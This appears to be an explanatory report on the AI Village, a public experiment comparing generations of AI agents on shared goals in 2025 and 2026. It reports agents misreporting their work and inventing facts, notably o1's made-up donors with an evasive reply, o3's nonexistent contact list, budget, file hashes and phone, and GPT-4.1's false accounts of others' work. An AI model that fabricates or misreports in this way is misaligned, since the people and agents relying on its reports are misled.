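# How agent behaviour changed as models were replaced in the AI Village

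## How the AI Village runs and which models took part

The AI Village is a public experiment in which a group of AI agents share a chat, work on their own computers and pursue open-ended goals, such as raising money for charity or running an online shop. Each agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a description of its situation, picks an action, receives the result and picks again. Sage, a nonprofit, opened the Village in April 2025 through AI Digest, its project for showing people what current AI systems can do, and anyone can watch the agents on the AI Digest website. The press feature *Bot on earth?* names the first four models as GPT-4o and o1, from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic. A much larger group of newer models has since replaced all four.

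That turnover allows a comparison between generations of models, since old and new agents have worked on similar goals with broadly similar tools. The comparison is rough because the organisers also changed many other things.

Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, said in mid-2025 on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The AI Village* that the approach is to give the agents a goal, let them pursue it, and see what current AI can do. The day before the recording, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the AI forecast *AI 2027*, had announced a $100,000 donation. His case for it, *My pitch for the AI Village*, put the right level of funding from the AI safety field at about $4 million a year, which he called a wild guess. Kokotajlo sees the Village as a qualitative benchmark, meaning that people learn from watching what the agents do, not from a score on fixed tasks.

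The AI Village differs from an ordinary benchmark. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, calls it "closer to a field site", a messy habitat that an observer visits over time. The organisers make a similar point in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, where Tekofsky describes the events as existence proofs. They show that an agent can do something or fail in a certain way, but not how often it would if Sage ran the same weeks again. Each model normally has a single persistent instance with its own memory, so there is usually no second copy to compare it with.

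### One turn of the loop

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that the Village's server sends the model a prompt at each turn. The prompt starts with the organisers' description of the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal. This is followed by the memory the agent has written for itself, then the latest events, which include new chat messages and the agent's own recent actions and reasoning. The model replies in a set format that selects a tool and fills in the details, such as a click at certain coordinates, text to type or a chat message. The server carries out the instruction on the agent's Linux machine, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt.

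The prompt, tools, memory system and chat together make up the scaffold, the software around the model. Sage adapted it from a demonstration that Anthropic had released of computer use, which means operating a computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. In the 2025 interview, Binksmith said the guiding idea was to stay out of the models' way. If Sage had tuned the scaffold to GPT-4o's weaknesses, it might well have held back later models.

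Even so, the scaffold is not quite the same for everyone. Claude models were good at working out where on a screenshot to click, Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution, and the older models from other companies often missed the button altogether. Sage therefore gave the non-Claude agents a function that returns the coordinates of a named button. He expected to remove it at some point, but in 2026 the prompt for Google's Gemini agents still told them to call it before every click. DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, works through typed commands alone and sometimes asks other agents to do the clicking. When an early GPT or Gemini agent got nowhere with a website, then, poor aim may explain as much as poor judgement. (A second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which Sage ran in a different scaffold, seemed about as competent as the first.)

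### Memory

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a few hours of clicking produces more than that. The scaffold handles this with memory consolidation. Every 40 actions or so, it encourages the agent to write down anything worth keeping. The scaffold adds this note to the end of the agent's memory and starts a new session without the recent events in the prompt. If the memory exceeds a maximum length, the agent must rewrite it to be shorter. The memory carries over from one goal to the next, indefinitely.

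The organisers limit how much of its memory an agent can discard, but only in forced rewrites. In May 2026 they made memory the goal for a day, and Gemini 3.1 Pro tested the limit. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that the agent tried to cut its memory from about 13,500 characters to about 4,000, and that the scaffold rejected the attempt and required at least 7,500.

An agent that has forgotten something can also use a history search tool. The agent asks a question about a range of dates, and another AI reads the full chat transcript for that period and answers.

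The system Binksmith described in summer 2025 was different. An agent could add a line to its memory after each chat message or computer session, and it compressed the memory when it got too long. Agents were therefore already writing notes and later condensing them, but not on a 40-action cycle. He didn't mention a history search among the tools either, and Sage probably added it later. An agent that lost track of its work in 2025 thus had less to fall back on than one in 2026.

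When agents compress their memories, they mostly lose their doubts, according to Kozobarich. An agent may note that it has checked a document thoroughly, and after a few rounds of summary the conclusion remains without whatever made it uncertain. Binksmith reports that an agent will also sometimes forget that it has a Twitter account and never post again. Memories can also go out of date. On 20 November 2026, the memory on AI Digest's *GPT-5* page still listed two joint leaders for the current project, while the memory of the same date on the site's *GPT-5.1* page listed one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, as sole leader. The memory on the *Claude Opus 5* page agrees with GPT-5.1's.

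A correct note may not help either. Claude Opus 4.7 had a rule in its memory to check for its own earlier messages before posting, but it sent duplicate feedback anyway. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves", and several agents responded by writing small scripts to do the checking. Some also moved most of their notes into outside files and kept only a short guide in memory. From then on, the agents' memories differed in design as well as content because of changes the agents had made themselves.

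The time taken by forty actions also varies widely between models. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page gives an average of 176 computer actions an hour, and its *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives 28. At those rates, the older model would reach the threshold in about 14 minutes and the newer one in about 86. Both figures are averages over long periods, and one action may be a single click or a long command, so they are a poor measure of how fast each model works. But they suggest that the older model summarises its own past far more often, which gives it more chances to lose or distort something.

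### The roster

When a leading company releases a new frontier model, Sage adds it to the Village. Agents seldom leave. Some leave because the company behind the model shuts it down. In a few cases Sage has retired an agent because it couldn't use the scaffold, as with xAI's Grok 4, or because it kept disrupting the others, as with OpenAI's o3. A retired agent can come back later with its memory intact.

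The organisers describe this policy in 2026, but it doesn't fit the first months. In April and May 2025 each new model replaced an existing one, which kept the roster at four models. On 18 August 2025 three models joined and none left. Since then the Village has mostly accumulated agents, so newer models work beside older ones.

The dates below come from AI Digest's timeline of the Village and its profile page for each agent, which is titled with the name of the agent's model. A dash means the profile listed no departure as of November 2026.

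| Model | Company | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2 April 2025 | 15 April 2025 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 2 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2 April 2025 (see below) | 24 April 2025 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2 April 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | 22 May 2025 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | between mid-November 2025 and early February 2026 |
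| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 24 April 2025 | – |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 22 May 2025 | 23 May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 23 May 2025 | 8 September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 18 August 2025 | date unknown |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 18 August 2025 | – |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 18 August 2025 | 29 October 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 30 September 2025 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 22 October 2025 | – |
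| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 14 November 2025 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 19 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 25 November 2025 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | late 2025 | date unknown |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 12 December 2025 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 18 February 2026 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 9 March 2026 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 16 March 2026 | – |
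| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 17 April 2026 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 20 May 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July 2026 | – |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 28 August 2026 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1 September 2026 | – |

AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* page lists that model as joining on 27 January 2025, two months before the public start. It gives a total of only 42 hours across 19 days, so whatever ran before April was brief and most likely a test. Tekofsky counts 19 models for 2025 and includes a "4o-mini", which must be the o4-mini that was in the Village for one day.

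The table does not give dates for every agent that took part. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, were there by 25 May 2026. In a message of 8 June, AI Digest (2026) mentioned Claude Opus 4.8 and retired a temporary "leader", a model that the agents had fine-tuned themselves. The latest roster, from November 2026, includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, and AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 5* page shows that model working on the same project. According to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page, a GPT-6 Luna arrived in September, and invitations went to the wrong agent because the names were so similar. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* page also mentions a separate GPT-6.1 Terra.

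### What else changed

If only the models had changed, a comparison between 2025 and 2026 would be fairly easy. Almost everything around them changed as well.

| Condition | How it changed |
|---|---|
| Running hours per day | 2 from April 2025; 3 from 18 July 2025; 4 from 22 October 2025; 8 by late July 2026 |
| Number of agents | 4 until 18 August 2025, then 7; 11 around the end of 2025; over 15 in June 2026; later 27 |
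| Human access to the chat | Open to all viewers at first; closed midway through the shop contest of 26 June to 15 July 2025 (Tekofsky) or in August 2025 (Binksmith) |
| Chat rooms | One shared chat at first; #best and #rest by May 2026; a general room, smaller assigned rooms and a leaders' room in November 2026 |
| Contacting people | No approval needed at first; an instruction against unsolicited messages after the outreach of late 2025; approval by Sage for each approach by June 2026 |
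| Goals | Several weeks each in spring 2025; mostly one week from August 2025; individual goals for agents from July 2026 |
| Memory | A line after each message or computer session in mid-2025; consolidation about every 40 actions by May 2026 |
| Idle agents | Automatic reminders to carry on by May 2026 |

Running hours are the hours the Village was switched on. AI Digest calls them "agent hours" in its timeline, which is misleading because a five-day week at three hours a day counts as 15 however many agents took part. The total across all agents rose from 8 hours a day at the start to 216, if all 27 agents ran for a full eight hours. One week on the late-2026 schedule is 40 running hours, close to the 48 that the agents had in 2025 to organise a public event. A later group would therefore be expected to produce more, even if the models were identical.

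The move to eight hours a day has no published date. Binksmith described a four-hour day in an account that the AI Village newsletter archive dates to 16 June 2026. A later version of the same text on the newsletter gives eight hours, from 9am to 5pm Pacific time. Claude Opus 5 joined on 24 July and was active for 725 hours over 91 days, almost exactly eight hours a day, so the longer schedule had probably started by the time it joined.

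Tekofsky and Binksmith differ on when viewers could post in the chat. Binksmith says any viewer could post from April to August 2025, while Tekofsky, whose date is more specific, describes July to September as a period with no humans in it. The timeline records a human finding a working link for the agents in mid-August, but that person may not have come through the chat, because the agents were then experimenting with a tool for asking humans to do tasks. The difference matters because viewers influenced what the agents did that summer. They got agents unstuck, sent them on random errands and sometimes trolled them. Binksmith thinks the first generation needed viewers' help to make progress.

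The agents still have contact with people now that the chat is closed. They receive email, and Sage sends a message at the start of each goal and perhaps one to four more during the week. According to AI Digest's *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, agents can also ask for help by writing to the staff, or by filling in a form that asks the wider community to help with a particular task.

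The two rooms separate the agents by ability. The most capable models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in #best with the best open-source model, and the other agents are in #rest. On 25 May 2026, #best contained Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. Weaker agents distract the strongest ones less than they did in the single chat of 2025, which makes the newest models look slightly better than their predecessors.

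Agents must now get Sage's approval before they contact a stranger or post on a site meant for people. They tell Sage whom they want to reach and what they want to write, and Sage approves only what would be of substantial value to the recipient. Replies and messages to AIs outside the Village need no approval. Sage introduced the rule because agents kept overestimating how welcome their messages would be. Newer agents that have to find donors or customers therefore work under a restriction that the agents of spring 2025 never faced.

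### The record and how far to trust it

The fullest source is AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which researchers can request through the HuggingFace website. It holds about 123,000 chat messages, 37,000 computer sessions, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million single turns at the computer, each with its screenshot. AI Digest adds to it about once a week. The exact prompts are missing, but there is a dated log of changes to the scaffold, which the organisers ask researchers to read before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time.

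Screenshots and logged actions are the best evidence of what an agent did. Chat messages and memories are weaker evidence because agents, especially older ones, misread their screens and misreport their own work. For example, an agent's chat message that it sent an email doesn't prove that it did.

The posts on AI Digest's *Village blog* come next. Tekofsky wrote most of them and Binksmith several, and both could see the logs and knew what they had asked the agents to do. But they are judging their own project, and Binksmith concedes that the staff can highlight only a fraction of what happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one of the posts, about its own shop. Kozobarich, who observed the Village as an outsider, also co-wrote a guest post there, so she isn't wholly independent.

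The short stories on the timeline and the profile pages are the easiest sources to read but the least reliable. Claude models write them, and the site warns that they may contain inaccuracies. AI Digest explains that the models that write its summaries never see inside the computer sessions, so they rely largely on what agents claimed in chat. The story on GPT-5's page places its arrival "on Day 1", but the same page dates it to 18 August 2025. That was Day 139 of the Village's count, which starts on 2 April 2025 and includes weekends. These Claude models also belong to the same family as many of the agents they describe, so a story in which a Claude agent outperforms the others is worth checking against the figures.

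## April to May 2025: a charity fundraiser with GPT-4o, o1 and two Claude models

The four original agents' first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as possible for it. They worked on it for 38 calendar days and, by AI Digest's count, 66 running hours, with the chat open to viewers throughout.

The agents settled on a charity on the first day. GPT-4o leaned towards the World Wildlife Fund, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4o* page, but o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had looked up figures from GiveWell, an organisation that compares charities by how much good a donation does. By those figures, saving a life through Helen Keller International's vitamin A programme cost about $3,500, and the group chose it. The agents later opened a second appeal, for the Malaria Consortium, because supporters in the EU couldn't donate to the first across borders, according to their text on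 JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* page.

The campaign ended on 9 May. In a last-day post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the agents reported $1,481 from 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and $503 from 9 supporters for the Malaria Consortium. The total was $1,984, or 28% of their $7,000 target. The totals on JustGiving match the reported amounts to within a dollar, with $1,481.00 on the page *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* and $502.26 on the Malaria Consortium page.

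### Who did the work and who gave the money

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the work. In *Season 1 Recap*, Tekofsky credits it with the first JustGiving page, an active Twitter account, a question-and-answer session, a press release and a forum post, and calls it "unambiguously our top performer". According to AI Digest, Claude's most popular tweets were a corporate parody in which mosquito executives panic about donations to malaria prevention. But it was not efficient. AI Digest reports that it spent three computer sessions planning Twitter updates before it posted any.

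Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried much the same things and did them worse. Both Claude models tried to set up a JustGiving page, and only the newer one succeeded. This is a better comparison between generations than the later replacements allow, because two models from one company attempted the same task at the same time with the same tools. It still isn't a pure test of ability, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran into an "I'm not a robot" box when it tried to open an account. Tekofsky says the Claude models refused to tick such boxes, while AI Digest says Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried several times and recognised that it couldn't pass.

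People watching the agents were the main source of donations in 2025, according to Tekofsky (2026) in *More capable AI, less money raised*, which gives no percentage. The agents' notes are consistent with this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory of 23 April lists four gifts to the Malaria Consortium. Two came from ImaginativeLocust and HorribleSwan, names that follow the same pattern as those of chat visitors such as PracticalSlug, and two included messages congratulating the agents or Claude. The memory on AI Digest's *o1* page records an offer from a "ConvincingLark" to match donations. On the last day, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still writing to someone called Number72 about a promised gift in cryptocurrency.

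Viewers helped with the work as well, for example by pointing out mistakes that the agents had missed. Nobody knows how much the agents would have raised from a public that couldn't talk to them. (When newer models repeated the fundraiser in 2026, without viewers in the chat, they raised $510.)

The timing of the donations is weak evidence about the models. The combined total was $400 in o1's memory, whose last sessions date from 15 April, and $1,678 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory eight days later. Nearly two thirds of the money therefore arrived in about a week, just after GPT-4.1 and o3 had joined. But the two pages had only 26 supporters over the whole campaign, who gave an average of $76, so a few generous people could account for the jump. Tekofsky's *The AI Village in Numbers* again credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with running most of the fundraiser.

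### From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1

Sage replaced three of the four original agents between 15 and 24 April. The new agents joined after the charity was chosen and the donation page was running, and they had to learn the campaign from scratch, so their work differed somewhat from their predecessors'.

GPT-4o's main problem was that it paused itself on successive days, for reasons the organisers couldn't work out. Its profile lists 18 active hours over 12 days, compared with 30 hours over 13 days for o1. When it was active, it often opened the wrong program, repeatedly launching the drawing application XPaint while trying to check its email. It also spent several sessions stuck on a cryptocurrency wallet's screen for setting a new PIN. Poor mouse aim may explain some of these errors, but it is less likely to explain the pausing.

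GPT-4.1 took its place from 15 April to 22 May and had the opposite problem. It stayed awake and flooded the chat. AI Digest's *GPT-4.1* page counts 2,948 messages in 64 active hours, or 46 an hour. Many were status reports in formal, bureaucratic language. On Day 34 it concluded that o3 had locked the Gmail drafts folder, and within half an hour it posted more than 40 nearly identical messages saying it was pausing its review for that reason. During the next goal, viewers asked it to stop repeating itself, and it acknowledged each request several times.

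GPT-4.1 produced a lot of content, but it wasn't useful. Tekofsky reports that the model gave false accounts of what other agents had done, took on jobs such as opening a Twitter account and then abandoned them, and wrote documents that nobody used. The organisers eventually prompted it to go to sleep, although they had just removed another agent that slept too much.

The message rates below come from the GPT-4o and o1 pages. They appear to cover the fundraiser alone, since they include only models that took part in it.

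| Original agent | Messages per hour | Replacement | Messages per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.8 | GPT-4.1 | 37.8 |
| o1 | 11.3 | o3 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which stayed throughout, sent 13.9. Tekofsky cautions that an agent's chattiness is mostly due to API speeds and the scaffold rather than the model's decisions. The Village's server queries each model through an API, and a model that answers faster gets more turns per hour and so more chances to post.

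Speed doesn't explain very well why GPT-4.1 talked so much, though. It took 55 computer actions an hour during its time in the Village, about half of GPT-4o's 109. Counting both messages and actions, GPT-4.1 averaged roughly 100 an hour and GPT-4o 120, so the newer model probably wasn't getting more turns. It used nearly half its turns to send messages, compared with about a tenth for GPT-4o. The scaffold may still have contributed, for instance through how it presented new chat messages, but a fast connection alone wouldn't lead an agent to post the same announcement 40 times.

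### From o1 to o3

o1 could reason about the campaign much better than it could carry it out. It did useful research on charities, and it wrote a small script when someone asked for one. Then it spent six days trying to send one press release as an email attachment. It got the recipient wrong, or lost the subject line, or opened the dialog for inserting photos instead of the one for attaching files. When it tried to reach the Swiss newspaper *Blick*, the subject line kept ending up in the "To" field, and the session closed with the email unsent.

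The agents had divided the social media sites among themselves, and o1 got Reddit. It planned to collect "karma", the approval that other users give to comments, so that it could later post directly in the relevant forums. It took about five attempts to publish a comment, and Reddit suspended the account for being a bot before the plan could work. A more capable model might have commented sooner, but Reddit would have been just as hostile to bots. GPT-4o never got past Reddit's network security block.

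o1 also made things up. When Adam Binksmith pressed it about "major donors", it described three philanthropists and a family foundation with an interest in global health. None of them existed. As the doubts grew, it answered that it was "not at liberty to confirm or deny any specific identities just yet". The donors count as a hallucination, since nothing shows that o1 meant to deceive anyone, but a person who gave that answer would have a hard time being believed.

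o3 replaced it on 16 April and, like o1, concentrated on a single job. It made images for the campaign in ChatGPT and the design website Canva, and it eventually got them to the other agents. AI Digest's *o3* page adds that it set up the spreadsheet for tracking donations. So o3 finished things, which o1 seldom did. The comparison flatters it a little, because nobody suspends an account for drawing a banner, and making images doesn't depend on Gmail's address field. Nor did the change of model put an end to invention: during the next goal o3 came up with a contact list that didn't exist.

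### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Claude 3.5 Sonnet started well and then got stuck. From around Day 13, it repeatedly announced that it had just finished drafting a press release and would now format it. It wrote that it was repeating itself, but carried on. On its last afternoon, 23 April, it started three sessions within eight minutes, all labelled as a final check of the donations. A viewer had earlier asked whether it would like an upgrade to Claude 3.7, but it declined and promised to do better. Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it on 24 April.

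AI Digest attributes the replacement to memory problems, whereas Tekofsky presents all three changes as upgrades to more capable models as companies released them. If memory was the cause, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loop might have resulted as much from the notes it kept feeding itself as from its judgement.

The agents could rarely open each other's files on Google Drive, and none of the others had solved the problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to share a banner image, it uploaded the image to LimeWire, a different file-sharing service, and sent the others a link. Its predecessor had usually retried the sharing dialog when it broke. Switching to another method after one failed is the clearest improvement that any of the three replacements brought, though the evidence is a single episode, and Gemini later became known for getting stuck itself.

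Fundraising didn't speed up after Gemini joined. About $300 of the $1,984 came in after that, and the appeal for Helen Keller International gained one supporter and $30. The campaign was already three weeks old by then, and most viewers who wanted to give had probably done so.

### Errors the whole group shared

Some failures didn't depend on the model. Several agents typed the subject of an email into the "To" field. They also shared Google Drive files with anyone who had the link, but their teammates still got a "Page Not Found" error. On the last day, nobody could open the coordination documents. Only o3 could see its own spreadsheets, so the others posted their updates in the chat and o3 copied them into the spreadsheets.

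Many of those documents were unnecessary. The agents spent so much time writing plans, progress trackers and reports on what they had learned that the organisers had to urge them to do something else. The number of unnecessary documents is unclear, because AI Digest's machine-written summaries give about 47 for the whole group in one place and about 73 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone in another. Agents also duplicated each other's work on tracking the donations, and the records were still unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's last memory lists $1,451 for one charity and $253 for the other, which adds up to $1,704, but it gives the combined total as $1,678.

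The open chat brought in donations and help, but it also let visitors easily distract the agents from the fundraiser. o1 played Wordle on the first day, Claude 3.7 Sonnet built a version of the arcade game Arkanoid, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave maths lessons in Spanish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet briefly looked into what effective altruism had to do with the video game company EA Sports.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the four models, made the most revealing mistake about its own situation when it carried out a task competently but failed to check whether it had the information it needed. It knew that donors who are thanked are more likely to give again, so it opened Gmail and wrote a thank-you message. It had no address to send it to, so it invented one. When the email failed, it treated the failure as a technical fault until a human pointed out that the address wasn't real.

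On Day 35, three days before the end, the agents discovered that each of them had its own computer. They had assumed for weeks that they were all sharing one, which may explain why GPT-4.1 had waited the day before for o3 to release the drafts folder. AI Digest records that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which joined on Day 182, also had to find this out for itself.

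## May to June 2025: a public event and o3's invented contact list

Sage let the agents choose their second goal. They proposed writing a joint interactive story, and the organisers hinted that this was a modest aim for a group of frontier models. The agents then combined it with a suggestion from Twitter, and on 15 May Binksmith confirmed that the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, the goal ran for 48 hours between Day 45 and Day 78, at two hours each weekday for 24 weekdays. On the last evening, 18 June, 23 people gathered in Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear the story, "Resonance".

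According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, GPT-4.1 wrote the whole story in the chat within the first few hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it into Google Slides. The agents spent most of the following month looking for a venue and people to invite.

### o4-mini and Claude Opus 4

o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, took GPT-4.1's place on 22 May. AI Digest's *o4-mini* page gives it three active hours and 103 messages. It asked everyone for status updates, promised to finish the project by 6 June, and told the group that the master draft of "Resonance" ran to about 4,500 words, or 8,000 with all the branches. It had never opened a master draft. There wasn't one in Google Drive, only fragments spread over several documents. Binksmith told it in the chat that it seemed to be making things up and would confuse the other agents. o4-mini apologised for having "presented assumptions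 as facts" and went to look for the file.

Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's newest model, replaced o4-mini the next day. Three hours is far too short a time to judge a model, but the word counts are useful to compare with what o3 did later. An organiser challenged o4-mini's claim on the day the agent made it, and o4-mini withdrew it.

From 23 May the roster was Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soon after, when someone told Gemini to leave a long computer session, it posted more than 40 messages in a row announcing that it was about to stop. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent ends a session by calling a function, but Gemini was sending chat messages instead.

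### The search for a venue

o3 took charge of finding a venue and started from a budget that nobody had given it. Binksmith put the invented sum at about $2,000. That is close to the $1,984 the agents had just raised for charity, which may be a coincidence. With this money in mind, the agents ranked expensive venues in spreadsheets and compared their wheelchair access and audiovisual equipment.

The agents rarely emailed venues. Over 26 days, o3 sent one email, although the search was its main job. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent three, and Claude Opus 4, which joined a week into the goal, sent four. AI Digest suspects that the search would have gone much better with a Claude model in charge. That may be right, but eight emails are weak evidence, and the seven from Claude models didn't secure a venue either. The count also leaves out other approaches to venues, such as an application to the Salesforce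 Tower.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet began negotiating with one venue before learning that it wanted $7,500. That figure was the venue's asking price, although some press reports describe it as a budget that o3 invented.

The agents then turned to free venues. Oakland's public library had a suitable room, but the library closed at 5:30pm on Saturdays and the agents had planned to start at 7pm. Other places required a permit or charitable status, and one needed 30 days to process an application. Anyone with no money and a month's notice would have met the same obstacles, so the failure to find a room is weaker evidence about the models than the small number of emails.

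When the library didn't answer, Claude Opus 4 concluded that somebody would have to phone. None of the agents could speak or hear. Opus recognised that it couldn't make the call, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed the organisers to ask them to make it. o3 told the others that it had a phone and would handle the calls. Binksmith also remembered an agent, probably o3, saying that it was on the phone with his colleague Zach.

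This is the clearest comparison between models in the goal, because all three faced the same obstacle with the same tools. Eventually a viewer offered to call, then noticed that the agents could book the room online. The agents still tried to open accounts with Zoom, Google Voice and other services in case they needed to phone someone later.

On 10 June Binksmith told the agents to stop looking for venues, choose a public park and focus on getting people to come. o3 promptly picked Dolores Park.

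### The list of 93 people

Once the venue was settled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a sign-up form and began advertising the event on Twitter. o3 told the others about a mailing list of 93 people and an alumni group of its own on the chat service Slack, but neither existed.

o3 instructed Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create one, and made an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The agents recorded the list in their memories as a fact, and all four began to search for it. According to AI Digest, o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. Several people in the chat told the agents that the list had never existed, and they kept searching.

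On 13 June, Binksmith told the agents "categorically" that they were wrong. He said he thought one of them had hallucinated the data and the others had then written it down. The agents gave up after four days of searching. During the search, Claude Opus 4 had tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, which produced the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet's version added three contacts at venues, and o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets.

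AI Digest's two accounts differ on when the contact list first came up. In the recap, o3 invents the list after choosing the park. That order fits the dates, since four working days from 10 June end on 13 June, the date of Binksmith's message. In the timeline, the agents are looking for the list as early as 3 June. But a Claude model wrote the timeline's story, which also has o4-mini arriving three days before it joined, so the recap is probably more reliable.

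The organisers could read most of this sequence in the logs: o3's claim, the empty file, the searches and the corrections from people in the chat. They could also read the agents' memories, so there is little reason to doubt that the list was in them. The causes are less certain, because Binksmith's explanation of how the list got into the memories was his own interpretation, and the recap says o3 came up with it "for no apparent reason".

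His explanation is plausible given how the memory system worked at the time. Agents added to their notes so often that o3's claim could reach all four memories within minutes, and each failed search gave them another chance to write about the list. The notes also helped the agents keep to their goal for a month. Binksmith says he had sent them the goal only once, at the start, and nothing in the standing prompt then reminded them of it.

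The agents' account of the list also seems to have changed. o3 first referred to a mailing list, but Binksmith's message addressed a belief that the sign-up form had collected responses and then lost them. If that was the same list, the agents could now explain why they couldn't find it, which would have made the correction harder to accept.

Tekofsky estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours. Eight hours is a sixth of the 48 running hours, and across four agents it comes to 32 hours of work. The Village ran for exactly eight hours in four days, so the estimate probably counts those days as a total loss. That slightly overstates it, because the agents were also trying to share their sign-up form that week. Viewers had to teach them to paste the link because o3 kept posting shortened versions that didn't work.

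On 16 June Claude Opus 4 opened the responses to the real form and found that eight people had signed up. Some of them may well have signed up while the agents were looking for the 93 contacts o3 had invented.

### o3's placeholder data

The list fits a habit that Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, calls placeholder expansion. When o3 lacks a piece of information, it makes up a plausible stand-in so that it can carry on, and stores it in memory. When o3 later compresses that memory, it loses the note that the data was made up and then treats the data as real.

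There is good evidence for the first step. The organisers gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account. It got stuck and proposed an invented name and password. When agents with fresh memories had to make personal websites, o3 built its site around a made-up human called Alex Doe. Months of muddled notes can't explain either case, because o3 had none yet.

The later steps depend on the organisers' comparison of how often each model in the Village invented placeholder data and then forgot it was fake. o3 did this a lot, and Tekofsky reports that none of the other agents had the habit. But she gives no counts, and the Village had only one long-running instance of o3. There is also no sign that o3 first wrote down the 93 contacts as placeholders, so it may have presented them as real from the beginning.

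One of o3's odder claims does seem to have followed this route. A viewer had suggested that venues weren't replying because the emails came from "Claude 3.7 Sonnet", which made them look like spam. The agents adopted pseudonyms, and o3 became Olivia Zhao. Other agents began to use the name in the chat. By the time of the event, o3 was insisting to a human volunteer that its name was Olivia Zhao and that it had a mobile phone. It could have been keeping up the pseudonym, but it still had no phone.

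Binksmith offered a different explanation, with little confidence. In an ordinary chat, a model that writes "I'm checking the data" may then give a better answer even though it has checked nothing, but in the Village other agents act on that statement. He also thought that o3 had been hallucinating increasingly often. Errors would be expected to grow if false notes were accumulating, although he attributed much of the problem to the model's character.

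Tests outside the Village also suggest that o3 itself was prone to making things up. The AI Incident Database cites a press report that o3 hallucinated on 33% of questions in a benchmark about public figures, twice the rate of OpenAI's previous reasoning system. OECD's *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025) lists o3 and o4-mini as a hazard for the same reason. o3 was therefore probably more likely to make things up than o1, which it had replaced.

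o3 didn't describe itself that way. In an onboarding worksheet from September 2025, AI Digest asked what set it apart from other language models, and it answered that it was less afraid of saying "I don't know".

### Did agreeable teammates spread the error?

Tekofsky blames the spread of the list on "sycophantic agreement", meaning that the other agents went along with o3 because models tend to be agreeable. AI Digest's counts of requests between agents offer a rough test of this. Other agents agreed to 96% of o3's 192 requests and carried out 71%, while o3 agreed to all 51 of their requests and carried out 82%. Agents in the Village nearly always agreed to requests, so o3 got no special deference.

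These counts cover o3's whole stay, from April to November 2025, and agreeing to do something is different from believing a claim. The two were hard to separate here, though, because an agent that agrees to look for a contact list has more or less accepted that the list exists.

o3 stood out for how often it gave instructions. The chart on o4-mini's page appears to cover this goal alone, since it includes only the models that took part. It shows that o3 made 0.9 more requests an hour than it received. o4-mini made 0.4 more than it received, and the remaining agents all received more requests than they made. o3 had also appointed itself "ops lead", so its mistakes tended to become tasks for other agents.

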